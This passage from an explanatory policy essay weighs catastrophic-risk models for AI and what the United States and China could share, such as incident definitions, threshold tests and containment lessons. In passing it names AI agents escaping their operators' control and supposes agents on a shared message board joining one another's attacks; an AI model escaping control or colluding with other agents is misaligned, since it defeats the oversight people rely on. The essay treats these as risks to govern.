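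Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore remains a good reason not to approve or ban an AI system based on one exact probability of catastrophe, but it is a much weaker reason to avoid risk models altogether. A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to allow the release, and its assumptions will be harder to challenge.

### What rival states could share

An AI catastrophe would also harm people outside the country that sets the threshold. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) explains why a binding agreement between the United States and China is unlikely for now. The United States has little reason to limit its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its training methods or to its models' confidential weights, the numbers that determine how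 a model behaves. A single risk model that both countries can fully inspect is therefore not feasible.

GCSP is more hopeful because governments, including China's, worry about the same four extreme risks: cyberattacks on vital systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the US and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. The Shanghai AI Lab, working with the organisation Concordia, requires tests for extreme risks before release. However, it is much harder to agree on how large these dangers are, or what to give up to reduce them, than to agree on a list.

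The best subjects for exchange between two governments are dangers that would harm both, such as terrorists making a pathogen or AI agents escaping control. The governments could share definitions of incidents, outlines of accident scenarios, and lessons about containing agents. Sharing information about cyberattacks is harder, because each country may want to use AI against the other, and a high score on a test of a model's hacking ability would reveal that one of them has a weapon.

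Each country could also run agreed tests on its own models and report only whether they crossed a threshold. The other country could not verify the report, and a government with a secret lead would have a reason to lie. But some findings can be checked independently. If American researchers reported that agents with access to a common message board tend to join one another's attacks, Chinese researchers could test this on their own models. The report would reveal little about how capable the American models were.

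Microsoft wants countries to adopt common fields for incident reports and compatible test methods, so that one government can use another's evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend back-channels between governments and networks of experts, and argue that a crisis may make agreement newly possible. The Chernobyl accident, for example, led to international agreement on nuclear safety norms. The same researchers found that countries respond best to a crisis when they can use existing institutions and monitoring systems. A common incident form and a list of officials to call would take little work to prepare, and neither would require sharing a model's weights.
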